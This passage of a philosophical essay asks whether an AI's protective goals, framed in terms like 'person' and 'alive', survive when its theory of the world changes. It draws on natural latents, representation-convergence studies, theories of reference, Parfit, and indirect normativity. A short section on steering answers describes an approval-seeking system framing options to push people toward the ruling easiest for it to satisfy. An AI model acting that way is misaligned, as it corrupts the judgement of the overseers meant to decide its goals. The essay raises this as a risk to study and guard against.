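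If Worrall is right, a better theory of human beings will probably keep the regularities that people now describe with the word "person". Hungry people will still look for food, and daughters will still recognise their fathers. This is reassuring for supporters of the functional view, who think a person is a pattern of this kind. It is much less reassuring for supporters of the biological view of mind or animalism, because structural realism does not guarantee that a later theory will have a term for what they think a computer copy lacks.

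### Natural latents

The historical cases all involve human scientists, who may keep certain concepts because human brains find them convenient. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept must reappear in the model of any agent that makes the same predictions. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be detailed measurements of two separate parts of a gas. Alice and Bob give these observations the same probabilities but may explain them with different latent variables, *Λ*ᴬ for Alice and *Λ*ᴮ for Bob. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers rather than observes.

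A latent variable *Λ* is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once *Λ* is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Formally, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*).
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to determine *Λ*, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Temperature is the standard example. Measuring the temperature of one part of a gas at equilibrium also gives the temperature of the rest. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in that part reveal nothing more about the motions in the rest of the gas.

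Suppose Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, so that it accounts for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain all the information in *Λ*ᴬ, and everything they share has to pass through *Λ*ᴮ, so *Λ*ᴬ is a function of *Λ*ᴮ. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice to be certain, her latent variable must therefore be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same reasoning, of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

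Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. If mediation fails by at most *ε*ₘ and each observation leaves at most *ε*ᵣ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent variable, then Bob's latent variable determines hers to within *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ bits. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so it determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

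"Person" is not among the paper's examples, but "alive" comes close to satisfying redundancy. A doctor who feels a patient's pulse and a nurse who hears him talk will almost always agree that he is alive. "Alive" doesn't satisfy mediation, because a living patient's pulse and breathing both speed up when he runs, so each carries information about the other that "alive" leaves out. But the first half of the proof requires only redundancy from Alice's concept, since Bob's theory provides the mediation. So any new theory that fully explained how pulse and speech are connected would contain enough information to work out who is alive. The theory could also make new predictions about particle colliders, because Alice and Bob have to agree only about the observations in question.

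Being the same person over time may also qualify. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one part of a system stays fixed over a period while everything else is scrambled. Between the ages of 30 and 50, a woman keeps her genome and many of her childhood memories, and either could identify her at both ages. Being free meets the conditions less well, because in Greaves's secret lock-in, ordinary citizens can't tell from anything they observe whether they can still change course. This part of freedom therefore fails the redundancy condition for them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will carry over.

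After the last operation in a gradual upload, the doctor and the nurse no longer agree, because the patient talks but has no heartbeat. One observation suggests that he is alive and the other that he is dead. An agent that expected such cases to be rare could still find that "alive" was almost perfectly natural, because the errors in the theorem are averages over everything the agent expects to observe. If uploaded people made up one in a million of the cases it expected to observe, complete uncertainty about them would add only a millionth of a bit to the average. In the coin example, too, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few coins that are close to fair.

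Consciousness raises a further difficulty because the guarantee covers only what observations reveal. The functional and biological views of what a person is already agree about that part.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts converge in practice, and one of their reasons is that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Another is evidence from artificial neural networks, which turn each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network has learned from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the objects we see are shadows of a single reality.

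They tested it on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model represented the images and a language model represented the captions. For each item, the researchers found the *k* = 10 items with the most similar representations in each model. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*,

the share of neighbours that appear in both sets, averaged over all items. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

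Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the score depends heavily on how many items the models choose from. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, it fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items, where chance is about 1%, to 0.8% with 15 million, which is still far above chance. In a small collection, both models may select the same picture of a car because there are few others. In a large one, the vision model may select a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Among recent models, it also stopped rising with language ability. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within each category differently.

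Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify statistical effects that can make unrelated networks look similar. Longer representations raise the scores on measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Deeper networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and found a threshold *τ* that about 95% of the shuffled scores did not exceed. The corrected score is

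max((*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), 0).

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

Other researchers dispute what this result means. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the agreement that remains after the correction may be coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) observes that the measures differ in both what they compare and their scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the correction may remove the trend in CKA because of how it treats the best match between layers, so overall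 convergence remains an open question.

Some of the similarity also has nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models' average CKA was 0.864 before training, when their parameters were random, and 0.612 afterwards, so a shared architecture can produce a great deal of similarity by itself. CKA is sensitive to the length of the representations, so these scores need some caution too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that matching patterns may be spurious correlations. It suggests that a better test would examine how a system uses its representations in a task. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", finds no consensus on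 what the networks are converging to.

### Networks that meet unfamiliar matter

The closest evidence about physics comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. On familiar structures, models that better predicted a material's energy had representations closer to those of the best model. Training data influenced the representations more than architecture did.

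The researchers then gave models of materials a set of molecules very unlike their training data. Nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. The representations were similar only because they all left out the same differences between the molecules. In the same way, several protective systems might all classify uploaded people as alive, or all classify them as dead, because none of the systems had learned anything relevant to the question.

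None of these experiments involved a system that had revised its physics. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so human concepts shaped the data before any network was trained on them. Many of the models of matter learned from simulations based on today's quantum theory, so they may be converging on that theory as much as on matter itself. The results suggest that a system trained on human data would start out with something like the concept "person", at least for ordinary people. They can't show whether it would keep that concept after finding a better theory. They also provide little evidence about systems that predict the effects of their own actions, as a protective system must. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that case as largely unexplored.

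### The physics student and the believer

Humans are the only agents known to have revised their physics, and people disagree about how such revisions affect their goals. Students of quantum mechanics learn that the world is very different from the classical picture they grew up with, yet they don't usually change their taste in art or stop loving their families. But a believer who loses faith in God may give up prayer, a vocation and much of a moral code.

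Commenters on Ngo's LessWrong post *Which values are stable under ontology* disagree about this. One argues that people's real values always survive, since people did not stop caring about each other when they stopped believing in immortal souls and decided that human beings consist of atoms. On this view, someone who loses faith may have wanted something that went with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can now look for that directly. The commenter compares this person to a boy who is disappointed that his mother had no time to bake the cake he expected, but who likes cake as much as before.

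Another commenter replies that the boy's liking for cake never depended on whether this particular cake existed, whereas many believers think that God's existence makes other things good. A third describes a robot that cares only about pleasant experiences and discovers that nobody in its universe has any experiences, so it has nothing left to pursue. The first commenter accepts this and says that the universe is worthless to such a robot. He also suggests that values might be defined as whatever survives a change of ontology, but that would make his claim true by definition and useless as a prediction.

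The student and the believer differ mainly in what their goals were about. The student's love of painting had nothing to do with particles, so a new theory of particles didn't affect it, while the believer's goals were about God. The student also had many other goals, and feelings such as hunger and affection that don't depend on any theory. An AI system whose only goal was defined in terms of its current ontology would be more like the robot, so the fact that people adapt easily to quantum mechanics is weak evidence that such a system would adapt easily to a new theory.

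### Ngo's analysis of stable values

Ngo asks in *Science-informed normativity* whether people's values converge or diverge as their ontologies improve. He imagines an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian. The egoist no longer believes in a single future self, so he begins to care somewhat about people who are partly him, and his values move closer to the utilitarian's.

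Values can also diverge. Two people who both refuse to coerce others might come to see themselves as made up of many parts with different aims. One might then decide that using guilt to force himself to work is a kind of coercion and try to stop, while the other decides that only coercing other people counts. Ngo doubts that there is a unique reasonable way to extend the principle they started with. In the gradual upload, people's uses of "person" could either converge or diverge. If survival is a matter of degree, supporters of rival theories might agree that a patient with half a natural brain had partly survived. But they might also measure the degree by different features and disagree as much as before.

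In the LessWrong post, Ngo argues that human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Concepts that start this way tend to be messy and limited, and people may find it hard to keep caring about them once they understand them deeply. Ngo's example is someone who thinks betting is wrong and then learns that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet, so the rule would forbid everything.

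Several readers thought this conclusion was hasty. One pointed out that buying groceries still carries low risk and moderate reward, which makes it very different from gambling, so the older, narrower category makes perfect sense. Another defended the concept of happiness, which Ngo suspects might not make much sense given a complete understanding of minds. This reader argued that happiness is useful for describing human beings at one level, whether or not it appears at any other.

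The same reply helps with "free". A complete theory of the brain might show that causes outside a person's control produce every decision, so that in one sense nobody is free. Even then, a woman in a locked cell would be unable to go home, while someone outside it could. The freedom condition in the sample criterion is about that difference. A technology that changed what people wanted would be a bigger problem for the condition, because someone who had lost all desire to leave could stay in an unlocked cell for the rest of her life.

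### Evidence that would settle the question

A better historical test would choose terms without regard to whether they survived. Researchers could take several hundred common nouns from an eighteenth-century dictionary and check how many still apply to roughly the same things. Unlike Laudan's list, this sample would give a survival rate. It would also show whether words for observable things last longer than words for hidden causes, as the cases of "alive" and "vital force" suggest.

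Experiments could test artificial systems more directly. Researchers could build a simulated world whose inhabitants behave in complicated ways, and train agents to protect them using a description of their everyday lives. Some agents would then discover that the inhabitants are made of something they had never heard of, while a control group would keep the old theory. If the agents with the new theory kept protecting the same inhabitants, and researchers could still find the old concept in their representations with only a small error, measured in bits, the concept would have survived an ontological revision. The training data should contain as few human labels as possible, because otherwise the agents might only be repeating their designers' categories.

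The test would also need unusual cases, such as inhabitants who copied themselves or gradually replaced their parts. Researchers would have to report these cases separately, since an average over all cases would hide them. If independently trained agents agreed about ordinary inhabitants but disagreed about copies, the concept would have survived only for ordinary inhabitants. If they also agreed about copies, researchers would still have to check whether the agents were all missing the same information, as the models of matter were when they were given unfamiliar molecules.

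## Whether reinterpretation is a discovery or a choice, and who should make it

Two protective systems could learn the same new physics and agree about every ordinary person, yet disagree about whether a computer copy of a man's mind is a human being. One of them may have missed a fact, or the term "human being" may never have been precise enough to settle the question. In the second case, neither system would be mistaken, and someone would have to decide how to use the term from now on. A capable system might be better than its designers at finding facts, but being good at physics doesn't entitle anyone to make that decision for humanity.

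### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field, who proposed that a term can refer partially to several things, argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's "mass" was such a term. Relativity has two quantities that resemble Newton's. A body's proper mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass, *m*, increases with its speed *v*:

*m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

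where *c* is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% greater.

Newtonian physicists believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. The first belief is true only of proper mass, and the second only of relativistic mass. Both beliefs were central to the theory, and Field found nothing in the physicists' use of the word "mass" that favoured one quantity over the other. He concluded that the word had partially referred to both.

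Field treated old sentences about mass as supervaluationists treat sentences about baldness. Such a sentence is true only if it is true on both readings of "mass", as relativistic mass and as proper mass, and false only if it is false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" was true, but "a body keeps the same mass when it speeds up" was neither true nor false. Most physicists now use "mass" for proper mass. On Field's view, they chose this meaning rather than discovering that Newton had intended it.

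The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this claim as less sweeping than some other arguments that reference is indeterminate. For example, Hilary Putnam argued in 1983 that every theory has interpretations its authors never intended, which would make all reference indeterminate. Field's argument applies only where a later theory offers rival candidates for what a term refers to, so someone could accept it for "mass" and still think that "gold" refers to exactly one substance.

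"Human being" could be like "mass", with organisms and patterns of mental states as the two things it might refer to. It would then be true that everyone in an ordinary town is a human being, but neither true nor false that the copy is one. Even a system with unlimited computing power could not discover whether the copy is a human being, because there would be no answer to discover.

### The reply from causal theories

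According to causal theories of reference, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they had false beliefs about it. Putnam (1973) defended such a theory with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. People there call XYZ "water", but our word "water" refers only to the substance in our own lakes, and did so before anyone knew that this was H₂O.

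"Mass" would then name whatever property the Newtonians were measuring, even though they were mistaken about it. If "human being" works the same way, it refers to the kind of thing people first applied it to. A system could investigate what kind of thing that was and report the result as a discovery.

However, the people who introduce a word must single out one thing for it to mean. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, describes someone who points at a cat and says "cat", which leaves open whether the word covers cats, furry things or everything with four legs. Only a further description can settle this. The bodies that early physicists weighed had both kinds of mass, in almost equal amounts. Likewise, everyone people first called human was both an organism and a mind, so pointing at them would not show which of the two the word referred to.

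*Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) adds two objections to causal theories. The chemists who introduced "phlogiston" were in contact with air without oxygen, so a causal theory threatens to make the word refer to that, when it seems to refer to nothing. Physicists also introduced "neutrino" and "quark" before any experiment had detected these particles, so they had no samples to name. The phlogiston objection also affects the religious order, because a causal theory might imply that "soul" always referred to the brain, which produced the thoughts that people attributed to souls. The order's instruction would then have a definite meaning that its founders would not have recognised.

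Papineau's view lies between discovery and choice. He thinks that nothing determines exactly which assumptions belong to a term's definition, but that this is usually harmless because every reasonable definition picks out the same thing. When it isn't harmless, he recommends making the definition more precise. His example is "belief". Some models of the brain suggest that no mental state has the internal structure people commonly ascribe to beliefs. Whether this would mean that there are no beliefs depends on whether that structure is part of the definition of "belief", and Papineau thinks there is no answer to that question. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether living tissue is part of the definition of "human being". Scientists could discover that the definition needs to be more precise, but someone would still have to choose how to revise it.

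Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held the more radical view that even the meaning of words used to report observations depends on theory (Sankey 2000, *The language of science*). Kuhn claimed that Copernicus changed the meaning of "earth", because his opponents had used the word partly to mean something that stays still. If they are right, the everyday words in a human-scale criterion are no safer from changes in theory than technical ones.

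Norton replies that both sides in that dispute were talking about the thing we stand on, because there was nothing else nearby for the word to refer to. He compares this to weighing a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each. If the total is 51 grams, there are ten coins, since the number must be whole. Norton calls a range of possible referents "sparse" when the candidates are far apart, and argues that a term with a sparse range can keep its referent through large changes in theory. In a "dense" range, where each candidate has close neighbours, a small change in theory can shift the referent. He thinks "mass" has a sparse range, but he compares Newton's mass with a single relativistic quantity, and Field's argument depends on there being two.

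For most of history, the possible referents of "human being" have been sparse. Neither a corpse nor a chimpanzee was a close rival to a living person. A working copy of someone's mind would be, and uploading a patient gradually over 100 months would produce a slightly different version each month. Technology could therefore make the range dense, so that settling what "human being" refers to would be a choice rather than a discovery. Norton associates sparse ranges with realism about science and dense ones with antirealism, and doesn't expect the two sides to agree. But a realist could accept that these patients were real and that "human being" had no sharp boundary among them.

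Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests judging whether a term in physics refers by looking only at the conditions under which its theory is accurate. Applying this test to persons would support the common-sense view that "human being" has referred all along. It would not help with the copy, because under ordinary conditions one could take "human being" to refer to either an organism or a mind.

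### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Arbital's diamond-making agent faces a similar choice when it learns that atoms have parts. Its programmers told it to count carbon atoms, but they didn't know about neutrons, so they never said whether carbon-14 counts. The decision also affects ordinary diamonds, because about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one extra neutron. If the agent counted only carbon-12 as carbon, an atom would qualify only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, and about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would not.

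Arbital argues that people are in the same position with chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but then we learn that minds depend on brain regions and separate abilities, some of which chimpanzees share. If we redefine "person" in terms of these parts, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees whether or not anyone had them in mind. Requiring recursive language would exclude them, but it would also exclude human babies.

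Arbital suggests separating the routine part of the problem from these edge cases. An agent might first work out how to redefine carbon as if carbon-12 were the only isotope, then identify the unusual isotopes and ask about them. A protective system could likewise work out for itself that ordinary people consist of quantum fields, and refer questions about copies to someone else. This would keep the number of choices small, provided the system could recognise edge cases.

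### Parfit and Johnston on what should concern us

Philosophers who agree about what a person is can still disagree about how much that should affect what we care about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it should change what we care about. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a woman's brain into a different body, with both resulting people having her memories and character. She can't be both of them, and there is no reason to say that she is one rather than the other. Yet if only one transplant had succeeded, she would have survived, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which usually accompanies identity but doesn't require it.

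He thought people who accepted this would have less reason to fear death and to care specially about themselves in the distant future. He also considered a series of operations that replace more and more of someone's cells with another person's. He argued that in the middle of the series, the question "would that still be me?" is empty, because anyone who knows what the surgeons did knows everything there is to know. The same could be true halfway through gradual uploading, although whether the patient still feels anything might be a separate question with a definite answer.

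Mark Johnston replied in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997) that people's concern for themselves and their friends never depended on a metaphysical theory. A mother doesn't need to believe that some special fact, such as the existence of a soul, makes her daughter the same person from day to day in order to love her, so learning that no such fact exists gives her no reason to love her less. Johnston also objected to the inference that identity doesn't matter if it consists only of facts about cells and memories that don't matter in themselves. If everything consists of particles, the same inference would show that nothing matters.

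Johnston accepted that the woman whose brain the surgeons divide could reasonably care about both resulting people as she would about herself. But he regarded this as a sensible extension of ordinary concern to a strange case, which doesn't show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life.

Parfit held that psychological continuity is just as good when it has an unusual cause, which makes it easier to count conscious uploads as what we wanted to preserve. On Johnston's view, people should go on caring about human beings as before, and extending that concern to uploads needs a separate argument. A student who learns physics still loves her family, which supports Johnston, but a believer who loses her faith may give up prayer, which shows that some concerns do rest on metaphysics.

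Neither philosopher thinks that physics alone can determine what deserves concern. This doesn't prove that the answer is a choice. Parfit believed there are objective truths about what matters, and if he was right, a capable system might discover them. But its designers would have no agreed way to check whether it had, so they would still have to decide whether to trust its answer.

Johnston later argued in *Surviving Death* (2010) that the changes a person can survive depend partly on which future people she is disposed to care about as herself. If so, a society that sincerely came to identify with its uploads might be right that it would survive uploading, while a society with the same technology that didn't identify with them might not survive it.

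### Defining humanity by what we value

If the theory of persons can't settle the matter, the definition could start from what people value. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes three futures in which our species still exists. In one, a catastrophe leaves only a man and a woman, who can keep themselves alive but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. She argues that humanity has ended in all three, which suggests that "humanity" includes what people can do and how well they live.

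If humanity were defined only by its abilities and achievements, it could continue as computer uploads with no humans left. Finneron-Burns rejects this result and defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". To explain why bodies matter, she uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. Whether humans or machines write music may not matter objectively, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans.

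On this definition, uploading everyone would be extinction even if the functional view of mind were certainly true and every copy were happy. Finneron-Burns says that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. Bostrom and Ord, by contrast, could count such machines as part of humanity. In the pathogen example, a system that followed her position would choose the shelters without needing a theory of consciousness.

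Sauchelli, who begins with theories of what we are, finds this unpersuasive even as an account of what we value. People may feel kinship with human bodies, but he thinks this feeling should guide policy only if there is a strong enough reason to have it. A defender could answer that such feelings often need no further reason. A father, for example, doesn't have to justify caring more about his own son than about a cleverer child. But this argument defends a father's feelings more plausibly than it justifies treating a world full of happy copies as no better than an empty one.

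Under this definition, humanity has already ended when every life is wretched, so a system with the goal of protecting humanity might abandon people just when they most needed help. Feelings of kinship can also change. After several generations of living beside uploads, people might regard them as family. If the definition changed with their feelings, anyone who could influence those feelings could change the system's goal, but a fixed definition would no longer describe what people valued.

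### Leaving the decision to people

If reinterpretation is at least partly a choice, the designers could leave it to the people whom the goal protects. They would then specify the goal indirectly, by describing how to use human judgement to find out what humanity is, rather than defining humanity directly.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a mathematical version in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). Researchers would record one person's behaviour in great detail and define her as the simplest mathematical function that fits the record. They would then suppose that she has enormous time and computing power to think about what she wants. The utility function she finally writes down is the agent's goal. Nobody has to carry out this process, because the agent acts on its best estimate of the result.

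Christiano argues that people are more likely to describe a good process of reflection correctly than to write down their values correctly at the first attempt. The person in the process could also study new theories of physics and mind, so the designers wouldn't have to foresee them. In his later proposal for "approval-directed agents", the agent takes whichever action a person would rate most highly after considering it at length. He claims as one advantage that this avoids locking in the designers' early mistakes.

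Let *qₖ* be the agent's credence that reflection would end with the utility function *Uₖ*. The agent would choose the action *x* with the highest value of

Σₖ *qₖ* E[*Uₖ* | *x*],

where E[*Uₖ* | *x*] is the expected value of *Uₖ* if it takes *x*. The formula resembles expected choiceworthiness, but the weights concern what people would conclude, not which theory is true. Suppose the agent has 70% credence that people would come to count uploads as survivors, and that they would otherwise count uploading as extinction. Uploading everyone then has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69, compared with 0.94 for sheltering. The agent would choose the shelters, where people could continue to think about the question.

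The system could also let real people decide, each for herself. Suppose half of humanity uploads and half shelters, either half could continue alone, and the computers and shelters fail independently. On the functional view, humanity goes extinct only if both fail, a risk of 1% × 6%, or 0.06%. On the biological view or animalism, the risk is 6%. The risk of extinction is therefore no higher than if everyone had sheltered, whichever theory is true. But if the functional view is false, the half that uploaded has died, including any children whose parents chose for them.

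### Finding the people to ask

A system that consults people must be able to identify them, and Arbital warned that the term "programmer" needs rebinding just as "human" does.

One reply is that this rebinding is easier because the system only has to identify a few ordinary people, not every possible kind of person. Christiano's definition avoids referring to atoms by relying on a record of someone's behaviour. But the simplest function that fits the record might not match her behaviour closely in other situations. Arbital describes a program that predicts an agent's observations by simulating a whole universe, in which an advanced civilisation is trying to predict those same observations. Such a program could match the record perfectly without answering new questions as she would.

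Real judges also die, and a goal meant to last for millions of years needs their successors. If everyone has a vote on whether uploads are human, people must settle that question before they can count the votes. If the copies could vote, a woman who made a million copies of herself could outvote a city. People could prevent this by deciding who may vote before the first copy exists, and each generation could do the same for the next. This would work as long as someone foresaw each change.

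### Asking people who are uncertain themselves

People may not know what they want either. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that whatever utility function we seem to have uses an ontology very different from the fundamental one, and covers only some cases even within its own ontology. For example, when he considers a choice that affects an unimaginably large number of people, his answer is "I don't know". Others may give an essentially random answer in such cases without realising it, and a panel that voted confidently on uploading might be making the same mistake.

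Wei Dai also worries that people may lose some of their values when they adopt a more systematic way of making decisions. Someone may express some values only through habits, rules or social roles, such as being a good neighbour. If she then judges actions purely by their consequences, she may assume that doing so already accounts for all her values. Wei Dai isn't sure that this assumption is safe, and one reader replies that it is almost always wrong. A panel that drew up explicit criteria for survival could similarly leave out something that everyone cared about but nobody thought to mention.

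Another reader defends indirect specification, arguing that people might not be able to work out human goals in full even with centuries of thought. Designers would only have to describe the process of reflection abstractly, and an AI system could then predict the result of much longer reflection. The reader adds that an AI system able to do this might make the work unnecessary. This defense assumes that there is one result to predict. If people would reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, the designers would have to choose the order of the arguments.

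"I don't know" can still be a useful answer. A system designed to keep people clearly alive doesn't have to classify every possible arrangement of matter, because it can choose plans that avoid the unclear cases. For example, it can shelter people instead of uploading them. This fails if every available plan leads to an unclear case, as it would if the shelters were full and uploading were the only option left.

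### Theories that people cannot follow

De Blanc warned that programmers may not understand the ontology an agent has learned, and so may be unable to judge a translation. One reply is that they only need to understand the translation's consequences. Patients decide whether to have surgery without knowing biochemistry, because a doctor can tell them how likely they are to walk again.

But the doctor has to know which consequences to mention. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a dog's body into its mirror image. The dog's organs would work normally, but many molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, so the dog could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. An owner who had never heard of such molecules would look at the dog after the operation and agree that it was healthy. She would object only if someone thought to tell her that it couldn't digest its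 food.

A protective system could try to predict which facts would change people's minds and report those. To do this well, it would already need to understand a lot about what they value. It could start with familiar concerns such as food, pain and family, and people could ask further questions. But they might not know enough about the new theory to ask the right ones.

### Steering the answers

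Whoever explains a decision can influence it. In surveys about the experience machine, many more people said they would take a pill that gave them pleasure than said they would enter a machine. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since the pill left their perception of the world unchanged. But it suggests how much a system could influence a decision by choosing which version of an option to present. A system that optimized for approval would have a reason to seek whichever ruling was easiest to satisfy, and a ruling that uploads count as human might be much easier to satisfy than one that required keeping bodies alive.

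The designers could reduce this danger by separating the tasks. One system could explain the options without benefiting from any particular answer, while others argued for opposing interpretations and people questioned them. Christiano's hypothetical process is another defence, because the agent can't change what someone would have concluded without its interference. But the person in the process has to learn about the new theory somehow, so the designers would still have to distinguish explaining it from interfering. If Johnston is right that people's dispositions partly determine what they can survive, influencing their answer could even help make it true.

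### Why factual answers may not be enough

People could avoid ruling on each new case if a system could learn the meaning of "alive" from a large collection of factual answers. Some AI alignment researchers have argued that no finite collection would be enough. They consider a method that starts with a set *E* of easy cases, in which people can answer a yes-or-no question perfectly. It uses their answers to find a "reporter", a program that reads another system's internal calculations and answers the question in harder cases. The reporter must never answer yes when the correct answer is no, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one case outside *E*.

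Anyone with such a method could repeat it. If *B*₀ is the set of cases in which the first answer was yes and *B*₁ is the set in which the reporter answers yes, then *B*₀ ∪ *B*₁ still contains no mistakes. They can then add the new cases to *E* and look for another reporter. If the method always finds one while unanswered cases remain, it stops only when none are left.

Some of those cases will be as strange as the mirror-image dog. Whether that dog counts as "healthy" depends on what people want from a healthy dog, but the original answers contained only plain facts. The researchers doubt that the method could have learned people's values, and conclude that such a method probably can't exist. A method that stopped before the strange cases would also need to know what people value, to tell which changes go too far. Moving or turning a dog is harmless and mirror-reversing it is fatal, but a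 diamond would be just as good reversed.

The argument is informal. The researchers looked for a proof of impossibility but didn't find one, and they didn't show that repeating the method would eventually cover every case. One critic objects that the question was supposed to have an objective answer in every case, so cases that depend on values should have been left out. Without them, it is no longer surprising that factual answers might be enough. Another critic thinks the easy answers may contain enough information to show when to stop.

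These criticisms don't rule out a method that is reliable in ordinary cases, but they don't show how such a method would recognise a change as strange as the dog's reversal. Its designers could supply some of the missing information by asking about losses as well as facts. Besides asking whether a patient is alive, they could ask what his family would miss if he could still talk but had no heartbeat, or if he could talk and had a heartbeat but felt nothing.
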